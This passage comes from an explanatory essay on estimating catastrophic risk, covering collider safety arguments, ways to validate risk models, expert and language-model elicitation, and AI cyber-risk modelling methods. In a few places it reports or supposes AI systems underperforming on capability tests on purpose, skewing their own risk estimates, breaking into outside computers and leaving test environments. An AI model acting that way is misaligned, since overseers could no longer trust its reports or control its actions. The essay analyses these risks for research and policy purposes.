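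Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassurance about the bounds after Kent criticised it, and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version, and Kent knew of no effort to seek new authorisation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been much more open about the Lewis panel's criticisms of the *Reactor Safety Study*.

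Kent also compared the bounds with existing safety policy. British guidelines for nuclear waste aimed for a yearly risk below one in a million for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Scaling this up to the whole population suggests a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, some two million times stricter than the main bound from Dar and colleagues. This comparison is less convincing than the point about 120 deaths because it assumes society should apply its strictest standards everywhere. Kent allowed that the limit might be too strict if the physics brought large benefits.

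Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had considered a looser standard, which would accept any risk smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that a natural risk doesn't excuse an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

Neither group had said how confident it was in the assumptions behind its bounds. Ord and colleagues later counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.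 Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument using evidence about when planets form and got a bound of less than one in a trillion per year, which still supported the original conclusion.

Using several arguments protects well against such flaws, but only if the arguments can fail separately. A false assumption that they share can make them all fail at once, just as one careless worker can shut both valves in a reactor's cooling line. Kent warned about this in the collider case, because the bounds from cosmic rays relied on some of the same theoretical expectations they were meant to support.

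He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help assess it, and society to agree on an acceptable risk well in advance. Such experts may be hard to find, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. Johnson therefore suggests that judges who can't follow the physics should look at who made the assessment, what they stood to gain, and how many judgement calls the argument needed, because a simpler argument leaves less room for bias.

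Johnson also found that Kent had accidentally doubled the weakest of the bounds from Busza and colleagues. The error didn't affect Kent's argument, but it stayed in print for over a decade until Johnson asked him about the figures.

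## Validating a model of events that have not happened

Kent and Johnson found mistakes in the collider arguments by reading them closely. Validation instead compares a model, or part of one, with something outside it. This is fairly straightforward for floods. If a model predicts that a river will flood once in 50 years, but the town has recorded eight floods in the past century, the model is probably wrong, however sensible its assumptions look.

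Jackson and colleagues use flood records to illustrate the kind of data on past events that AI risk models lack. Nobody has documented near misses well either, so modellers have to use substitute tests, each of which checks something narrower than whether the final number is right.

### Trials of a single step

An experiment can sometimes check one parameter. The insurer assumed that only 20 criminal groups had the skill to attack hospitals, even with AI. Researchers could test this with an uplift trial, in which they give half of a group of novices an AI system and the other half only a search engine, then count how many in each half complete a realistic attack. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model.

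*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices in a physical biology laboratory. Novices with language models got further through the protocols than other novices, but were no more likely to complete a set of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic material. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

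This is evidence against a risk model that assumes AI helps novices a lot, but it isn't strong evidence, because few people in either group finished. Suppose 6 of 80 novices succeed with AI and 4 of 80 succeed without it. AI seems to raise the success rate by half, but the 95% confidence interval runs from less than half the rate without AI to about five times that rate. The result would be consistent with a model that assumes AI has no effect and with one that assumes it doubles the success rate.

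Such results also go out of date quickly. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the language models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding them back. By 2026 the advice had become more accurate, but only a new trial can show whether that is enough for more novices to finish.

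Trials on computers are easier to repeat than laboratory trials, but they don't test practical skills such as keeping cells alive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for written tasks and 47 people with scientific backgrounds for coding tasks.

A trial is a better test of a model if the modeller commits to a prediction first. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes to register predicted effect sizes before uplift trials in cybersecurity begin. It also proposes to review a model's estimates and choice of variables if its predictions fail, for example if the model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold but yearly figures show no visible effect.

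One of its models makes such a prediction about ransomware gangs that both lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. It predicts substantially more attacks per gang once AI systems reach top scores on BountyBench, a test of hacking ability, and the increase should be large enough for security firms to notice. But AI abilities and attack rates are both changing constantly, so a rise in attacks might have some other cause.

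### Backtesting on past incidents

Backtesting means running a model on an earlier period and comparing its results with what happened. The insurer's model predicts an average of 20 successful attacks a year. If hospitals suffered 26 last year, the model passes, because with that average the count would fall between 12 and 29 in about 19 years out of 20. A model that predicted an average of 40 would fail the same test.

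Passing the test doesn't show that the parts of the model are right. The insurer assumed 20 groups, each making 50 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success. If there are really 40 groups with a 1% chance, the expected number of successful attacks is still 20, so yearly totals can't show which version is right. But if the police arrested ten groups, expected attacks would fall by half in the first version and by only a quarter in the second.

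Records of AI incidents are also poor. Participants in a 2026 workshop described by Jackson and colleagues warned that estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and that developers may publicise their successes but not their failures. It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed to an incident.

Models of catastrophes that have not happened can be backtested only against the absence of those catastrophes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose because n years without an attack show only that the yearly risk is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. Thirty such years rule out only risks above about 10% a year, and most of those years came before attackers had any useful help from AI.

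### Stable rankings and agreement between models

Without any outcome data, a modeller can check whether the inputs' order of importance stays stable across experts, but this shows only that the model is coherent. The homeowner who forgot about the unlocked window could ask a hundred burglary experts about her gate and her dog and get a stable ranking that leaves out the window.

Comparing several models is more informative. Workshop participants largely agreed that the field would need many models, not a single best one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, people can be more confident in those answers, and if the answers differ, the modellers can find out which assumption made the difference. Models with different totals may also agree on something more useful, such as how to rank safeguards. For example, one model could estimate annual damage at $100 million and another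 at $1 billion, while both rank staff training above better backups.

Bayesian model averaging combines models by weighting each one according to how well it has predicted the data. If M₁ and M₂ are two models, D is the data and Y is the event of interest, then

P(Y | D) = P(Y | M₁, D) P(M₁ | D) + P(Y | M₂, D) P(M₂ | D).

P(M₁ | D), the weight on the first model given the data D, is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probability of the data under that model.

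Suppose the insurer gives equal weight to a model that predicts an average of 20 successful attacks a year and one that predicts 40, and then 26 occur. That count was about seven times as likely under the first model as under the second, so the weights become 88% and 12%. The combined forecast for next year is 0.88 × 20 + 0.12 × 40 ≈ 22 attacks, or about $112 million in losses.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the method has produced well-calibrated weather forecasts, but weather forecasters get new data every day. One AI risk model might put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and another at 40%, with the risk spread evenly over 49 years. If both start with equal weight, ten years without a catastrophe would move the weights only to 52% and 48%. The combined estimate would still depend almost entirely on the weights chosen at the start.

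Averaging the estimates of several models can't remove an error that the models share. If n models each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If ten models have typical errors of 10 percentage points and those errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 3 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the average is typically off by about 7.4 points, and adding a thousand more models only reduces that to about 7.1.

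AI risk models can easily share errors, because their builders read the same papers, consult the same few experts and use the same tests of AI ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that tests can understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the system underperformed on purpose. Every model that relied on those tests would then underestimate the risk, so close agreement among them wouldn't show that they were right.

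### Asking experts

When modellers have no experiment or record to use, they ask experts. The standard procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts write down estimates and reasons separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a variant called IDEA, in which the experts also discuss their first estimates as a group. To curb overconfidence, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

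The procedure is slow. One risk model can take up to a month of an expert's part-time work.

Analysts can score experts on questions that have known answers. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. But nobody knows which test questions would identify the experts who are best at forecasting AI catastrophe.

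Expert panels can disagree a lot about the probability of a single step. Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI systems of varying ability. The panels' answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and one panel's answers were consistently lower. Such differences compound when a model multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If one panel gave 60% for each of three steps and the other gave 43%, their overall estimates would be 22% and 8%.

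Even a well-run discussion doesn't necessarily make up for missing evidence. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars) spent months trying to change each other's minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes the results. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, though these figures are too old to use as current estimates. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

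### Language models as simulated experts

Language models playing experts are much quicker to consult than human experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave a language model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and had a language model act as the facilitator too. They couldn't check the panel's estimates of real risks, so they tested it on AI agents' scores on three hacking benchmarks, hiding one score at a time and asking the panel to predict it from the rest.

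For the two leading models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the panels' predictions and the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of this skill disappeared, so the panels were using relevant knowledge and not just patterns in the numbers.

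But predicting a missing score from similar scores is much easier than predicting what a new AI system will let criminals do. On one benchmark, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A risk model for next year's AI constantly has to make that kind of prediction. The panels were also overconfident. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases.

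Lorenz and Fritz also asked their panels the malware questions. GPT-5.1's answers differed from one human panel's by 5 points on average and Claude's by 12.8, so both models were closer to that panel than the other human panel was. This agreement is reassuring only if that panel's answers were accurate.

Other comparisons suggest that language models tend to give lower estimates than human experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average, but they resembled those of the more conservative humans, so the modellers warn that their totals may be too low. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five language models with senior and specialist security professionals on 18 questions. The models followed similar trends but gave consistently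 lower risk ratings. The paper says the models underestimate risk, but it shows only that they rate risk lower than the professionals do.

Personas running on the same language model also tend to give similar estimates, so five personas are not equivalent to five experts. On a set of ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points after discussion. Estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points after discussion. A modeller who uses the narrow final spread between personas to measure uncertainty will be far too confident. It is better to use several language models and report how much their estimates differ.

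The best argument for simulated experts is that modellers can question them again, which few research projects could afford to do with a human panel. In the ransomware study, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five personas on each panel started from $165,000, the product of those two figures. The researchers noticed this in the personas' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6% of the human median.

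Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic problem of circularity. A language model that estimates the danger from language models may share the blind spots of the systems it assesses. A more capable model might even infer what its estimates are for and deliberately skew them. They don't report any case of this, and they don't think the concern justifies excluding simulated experts. But it does suggest using simulated experts mainly for parameters that a trial can later check, such as how often staff click on fraudulent emails, and not for whether AI systems would deceive people.

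### The record of recent AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress can at least be checked within a few years. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters | 94% by September 2026 |
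| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
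| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

The misses are less independent than they look. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and he often made a forecast between the two outcomes. A forecaster who got that question wrong would have missed on mathematics, programming and revenue together.

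The results also depend on which forecasts are checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest public predictions" and found in August that four of the five it had settled were wrong, all because they expected too much too soon. One was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, which predicted unusually fast progress, and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. The fairest test is to have every forecaster answer the same fixed list of questions in advance, as the panel behind Todd's formal forecasts did.

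### What a miss on AI progress means for a model of harm

People who underestimated AI progress may not have underestimated the danger by a similar amount. It depends on where the progress forecast enters their model. Suppose a sceptic gave powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving this century and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, for a total risk of 0.4%. A worried expert gave 90% and 3.3%, for a total of about 3%. If powerful AI then arrives, the sceptic's estimate rises to 1% and the expert's to 3.3%. Most of the gap remains because it came from their disagreement about how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe, which its arrival doesn't test.

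The second number may need to change too. If AI arrives decades early, people have less time to prepare, and the sceptic may have been counting on that time. But the sceptic has to make that argument separately.

The last row of the table suggests that AI's effects can't be inferred directly from its abilities. AI improved at mathematics and programming much more than forecasters expected, while GDP and employment changed roughly as they expected. Harm likewise depends on what attackers, defenders and institutions do with the technology. Touzet and colleagues therefore list a validated link between laboratory tests and real-world risk among the field's priorities. However, the economic effects may only be delayed, and harm could come sooner because attackers don't have to wait for corporate purchasing approval.

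### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of existential risk from AI, though not to people making them as an academic exercise. They start from the premise that a government needs to justify its policies to the public, especially burdensome ones such as restricting the release of AI models, and shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

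Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether people would lose control of superintelligent AI.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus responded in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that many serious risks, such as a war turning nuclear, lack a good set of past cases, but officials still have to think about them. The reply also cites Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some news outlets were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasts can be useful in an unusual situation, but forecasters of extinction don't have daily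 news to update on or an answer within weeks, as these forecasters did.

Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance. This seems right for the whole chain from AI to extinction, but less true of individual steps, some of which researchers can test.

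That leaves judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that in the 2022 tournament, the estimate of an AI expert at the 75th percentile of concern was at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record at predicting elections may not carry over to AI catastrophe, and that ordinary scoring can't detect forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it accurately while the other never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better, it would take around a hundred million forecasts with a common logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

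Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. Suppose both answer the same 300 questions about rare events, and one says 1% every time while the other says one in a million. If none of the events happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by about 20 to 1. So we can detect when a forecaster exaggerates small risks, if somebody collects the right questions. The objection that skill may not carry over is much harder to answer.

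Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will lean towards the high end. This last point is weak because, as they say in a footnote, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, and the mean is the right figure for working out an expected loss.

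They set aside the reasons estimates might be too low because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That is a political position, and it doesn't make the estimates more likely to be too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies such as restricting AI development, and choose ones that would help across a range of possible risk levels, even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on their essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, he argued, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it. He also asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

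One commenter pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a particular law would change the risk. A single probability of doom doesn't measure that change, and it already includes a guess about what governments will do.

The essay gives governments a good reason to ignore bare numbers, such as a survey average that comes with no explanation. It is less persuasive against models that set out their steps, because a government can use those to compare safeguards without trusting the overall probability. A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to judge the risk. If it leaves AI development alone because it considers the risk "negligible", it has made an estimate that the public can't check.

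Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and say that a good record on those is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. They also wrote that anyone who must use extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. By Todd's count, the superforecasters have since done worse than the experts on milestones. This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' extinction estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%, though it doesn't show that the experts' estimate was better.

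### What the incidents of 2026 can test

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These incidents were far less severe than a catastrophe, but researchers can use them to test parts of a risk model.

Real incidents are most useful for testing a model's structure. One incident was enough to disprove the assumption that every AI-assisted attack has a human attacker behind it. Incidents can also test a probability, but only if the modeller wrote it down beforehand. If one model gave a break-in with no human attacker a 2% chance of happening in 2026 and another gave it 40%, the evidence favours the second by 20 to 1.

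Incidents are much less useful for estimating how often something happens, because outsiders rarely know how many times it could have happened. Three break-ins in a thousand long tasks would be alarming, while three in ten million would suggest the behaviour is rare. Even at that lower rate, a company that runs ten million tasks a week would still have to deal with about three break-ins a week.

The break-ins also provide little evidence about severity. Carlsmith's fourth step requires AI systems that seek power to do about a trillion dollars of damage in total. The break-ins make it more plausible that systems will take actions their developers didn't intend, but inferring a trillion dollars of damage from a few intrusions requires further assumptions. The break-ins don't show whether people could regain control of a much more capable system, either.

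Better records of near misses would help. Workshop participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. A similar system for AI could record which safeguards failed in each incident and which one finally worked. If monitoring software caught 45 of 50 agents that had left their test environments, a modeller could start from a 90% success rate for that safeguard. The true rate would be lower if other agents had left unnoticed.

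## Comparing rival methods by the same criteria

Without outcomes to check against, researchers have ranked methods for estimating catastrophic risk by other features, such as how well they handle uncertainty and how much work they take.

### Two rankings from the study of existential risk

Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, compared seven ways to estimate the probability of human extinction. They counted four as traditional:

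- simple elicitation, which means asking people for a probability;
- the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, in which an assessor splits the risk into separate threats and estimates each one;
- evidential reasoning, in which an assessor judges how far each piece of evidence points towards survival or extinction and may leave the rest undecided;
- Bayesian networks.

The other three were new. Influence modelling starts from a systematic scan of trends. In scenario anchoring, people imagine how humanity might die out before they give a probability. Possible-worlds modelling uses a lot of computing power to represent many possible futures.

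Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on nine criteria. Two were about effort, and three were about how academics, policymakers and the public would receive the results. The other four were transparency, accuracy in other fields, the ability to model extinction itself, and the ability to use scientific estimates of contributing events. They recommended combining the methods.

According to Beard and colleagues, Tonn and Stiefel wanted to show every method's results to a panel of experts, who would give an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would blend very different perspectives into one and lose some of what each offered. They also objected that it would make the work so demanding that researchers might not start. A partial remedy is to publish the methods' individual results beside the panel's judgement, so that readers can see how the panel used them.

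Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods from "very low" to "high" on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it measures doubt and avoids bias. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could apply the method, and utility is how much its results help people choose policies and explain risks.

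| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models and extrapolation from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapting large existing models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
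| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Surveys that give some experts more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

An asterisk marks a rating they were less sure of.

The analytical arguments do worst. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats you as equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live. There is then a 95% chance that you aren't among the first 5%, so the total number of people is probably less than 20 times the number born so far. The argument uses no information about actual hazards. Beard and colleagues think it could still supply a starting probability for people to update with evidence. Prediction markets have a good record on short-term questions,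 but they could never pay anyone who bet on human extinction.

About 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion. Beard and colleagues recommended structured elicitation for AI in particular. Researchers have since followed that advice in the 2022 persuasion tournament and in the cyberattack models described below.

Beard and colleagues didn't say how much each criterion should count, and adding up the ratings would repeat the mistake with ordinal scores. But some methods can be compared without weights. Fault trees match opinion surveys on three criteria and beat them on utility, so anyone who trusts the ratings should prefer fault trees, whichever criterion they care about most. Bayesian networks are likewise preferable to structured elicitation, because they are rated at least as good on every criterion and better on uncertainty.

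That result is awkward for a paper that recommends structured elicitation so strongly. But although the table ranks the two methods against each other, modellers would often use them together. Somebody has to supply the network's probabilities, and for AI that usually means a panel of experts.

### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), published a reply in 2020 and summarised it in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum noticed that the methods with better results are harder to use. Three methods score at least "medium" for uncertainty and six score at least "medium" for accessibility, but none does both. Harder methods aren't always better, however. Surveys that give some experts more weight are hard to run and score no higher than "low/medium" on any criterion.

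Baum also objected that most of the studies in the review hadn't estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe at all. Someone who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year still has to estimate how likely such a war is to end civilisation. If that probability is 10%, the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is 0.1% a year. A method may estimate the first probability well and the second badly, and a single rating would hide the difference.

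The most useful part of the reply is Baum's argument that estimating a probability is important only when it affects a decision. If a safeguard has no downside, people should adopt it whatever the size of the risk. Few AI safeguards have no downside, but even a costly one may not need a precise estimate. A safeguard that costs $10 million and prevents a tenth of the losses is worth buying if the expected loss is over $100 million, so the buyer needs to know only whether the expected loss exceeds that amount.

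### Building up the risk from attack scenarios

Malcolm Murray, Steve Barrett and their colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, have the most developed method for AI. They explain it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and apply it to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The modellers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which can give 560 combinations, and kept nine. They favoured common, realistic attacks in which they expected AI to make a difference.
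2. Build a model of each scenario. Expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. (The insurer's $100 million estimate has the same form.) The modellers break a successful attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.
3. Estimate each input for attackers without useful AI, from incident reports, case studies and an expert's review.
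4. Choose tests of AI ability. The modellers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.
5. Ask experts how each input would change with AI. A typical question is how likely a gang would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given puzzle were the hardest its AI could solve. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty.
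6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the answers.

The simulation produces a distribution of yearly damage, so the modellers can make claims such as "there is a 10% chance that damage will exceed $1 billion". In each run, it draws every input from the same expert. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which nearly halved the mean in Bates's survey.

The fifth step takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small businesses needed 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The team therefore used human experts for only that scenario and simulated experts for the other eight.

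In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access) by amateur hackers. An AI that could solve every task in the two tests would raise the risk much further. The modellers found that in some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging.

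In the other two scenarios, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. The friction that simulated experts expected from AI tools explains part of the fall. Another part came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the modellers fit a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose that without AI an attack most likely costs $2 million, with a range from $1 million to $27 million. The mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 27) / 6 = $6 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely cost to $3 million, with a narrower range of $2 million to $4 million. The mean is now (2 + 4 × 3 + 4) / 6 = $3 million. The model's average cost has fallen by half, even though the expert's estimate of the most likely cost rose.

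For the one scenario that both groups assessed, human experts predicted some increases more than ten times as large as those the simulated experts predicted. The modellers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they offer mainly so that other people can dispute them.

### Building a network around a threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start from the risk threshold rather than the attack. Many AI companies have published thresholds of hacking ability at which they would add safeguards. Most are vague, with phrases like "meaningful uplift", and few contain a number. The AI company Magic is among the few, with a threshold that includes a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI proposed a threshold of more than double the time saved on key hacking tasks, but later dropped it.

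Jackson and colleagues also criticise companies for treating thresholds as yes-or-no tests of ability, without probabilities. Many companies compare a new system with earlier AI rather than with a world without AI. If each system is only slightly more dangerous than the last, they can all pass while the total danger keeps growing.

The proposed alternative is a Bayesian network. The modeller splits a threshold into variables, each with a few possible states. The probabilities come from experts and data, and software recalculates the whole network when new evidence arrives.

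In an invented example, the chance that a phishing attack succeeds depends on whether the AI's email is as convincing as an expert fraudster's and whether the target has new email filters.

| Email | Old filters | New filters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 5% |
| Expert level | 40% | 20% |

Suppose 60% of targets have new filters, and experts think 30% of the AI's emails will reach expert level. An ordinary email succeeds 7% of the time on average and an expert-level one 28% of the time, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 28% = 13.3%.

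The experts' 30% is only an opinion, so the modeller counts it as a small set of imaginary tests, say three successes out of ten. Then the company runs ten real tests, and eight emails reach expert level. The combined total is 11 out of 20, or 55%, which raises the chance that an attack succeeds to about 19%. If the company had set its threshold at 15%, the system would now be over it. If every target installed new filters, the chance would fall back to about 13%.

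The paper uses a phishing case study to illustrate the approach but doesn't propose a definitive threshold. It expects early networks to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions. That is sensible, because Beard and colleagues warn that when evidence is sparse, the modeller's starting probabilities can strongly affect a network's results. If the experts' starting estimate of 30% had been given the weight of 100 tests instead of ten, it would have risen to only about 35%, leaving the system under its threshold.

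### Working through a list of hazards

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three colleagues, describes a method meant to reduce the chance of missing a hazard. Assessors start from a structured list rather than from familiar attacks. The list covers the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors ask what could go wrong if the system were good at it and if it were bad at it. They then trace each route between the system and the harm in both directions.

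The assessors can estimate likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm if it happens. With values of 50%, 8% and 10%, the result is 0.4%. The assessors report a wide band, such as "between 0.1% and 1%", instead of the exact figure. Halving or doubling any one of the three inputs would leave this result in the same band, so people who disagree moderately about one input can still agree on the band. Touzet and colleagues call methods like this semi-quantitative because they attach numbers to what are otherwise grades.

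The assessors combine the likelihood with a severity grade, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels. A workbook guides them through the process, and the results go into a report card.

Wide bands can hide important differences between risks. If each band of likelihood and severity covers a factor of ten, two risks with the same pair of grades can differ a hundredfold in expected harm. The bands are therefore better for spotting which hazards need study than for choosing between two safeguards that would each halve a risk. The long list of hazards is also a drawback, because it leaves a choice of scenarios that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls "potentially overwhelming".

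### How safety cases differ

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both begun to use them. A safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe and works down to the claims that support it, whereas a risk model follows events in the order they would happen, from hazard to harm.

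A risk model can supply evidence for a safety case, such as for a claim that the developer has identified every major hazard. But a safety case doesn't have to cover every hazard or estimate how likely each one is.

Some researchers have tried to put numbers on safety cases. This is hard because when a conclusion depends on many claims, each claim must be much more certain than the conclusion. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 90%. To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each claim.

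### Three methods against six tests

The table below applies the tests from earlier sections to the three AI methods. The grades are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with a reason should change the grade.

| Test | Attack scenarios | Bayesian network | List of hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fair: each model states its attacker, target and type of attack, but nine scenarios cover only part of the risk | Fair: the threshold fixes the question, but a small network covers little else | Good: assessors work through a list, so they are less likely to consider only familiar attacks |
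| Assumptions | Good: the modellers explain their simplifications, and the experts give reasons for their estimates | Fair: arrows show what depends on what, but a large network has too many probabilities to justify one by one | Good: assessors have to write down their reasoning |
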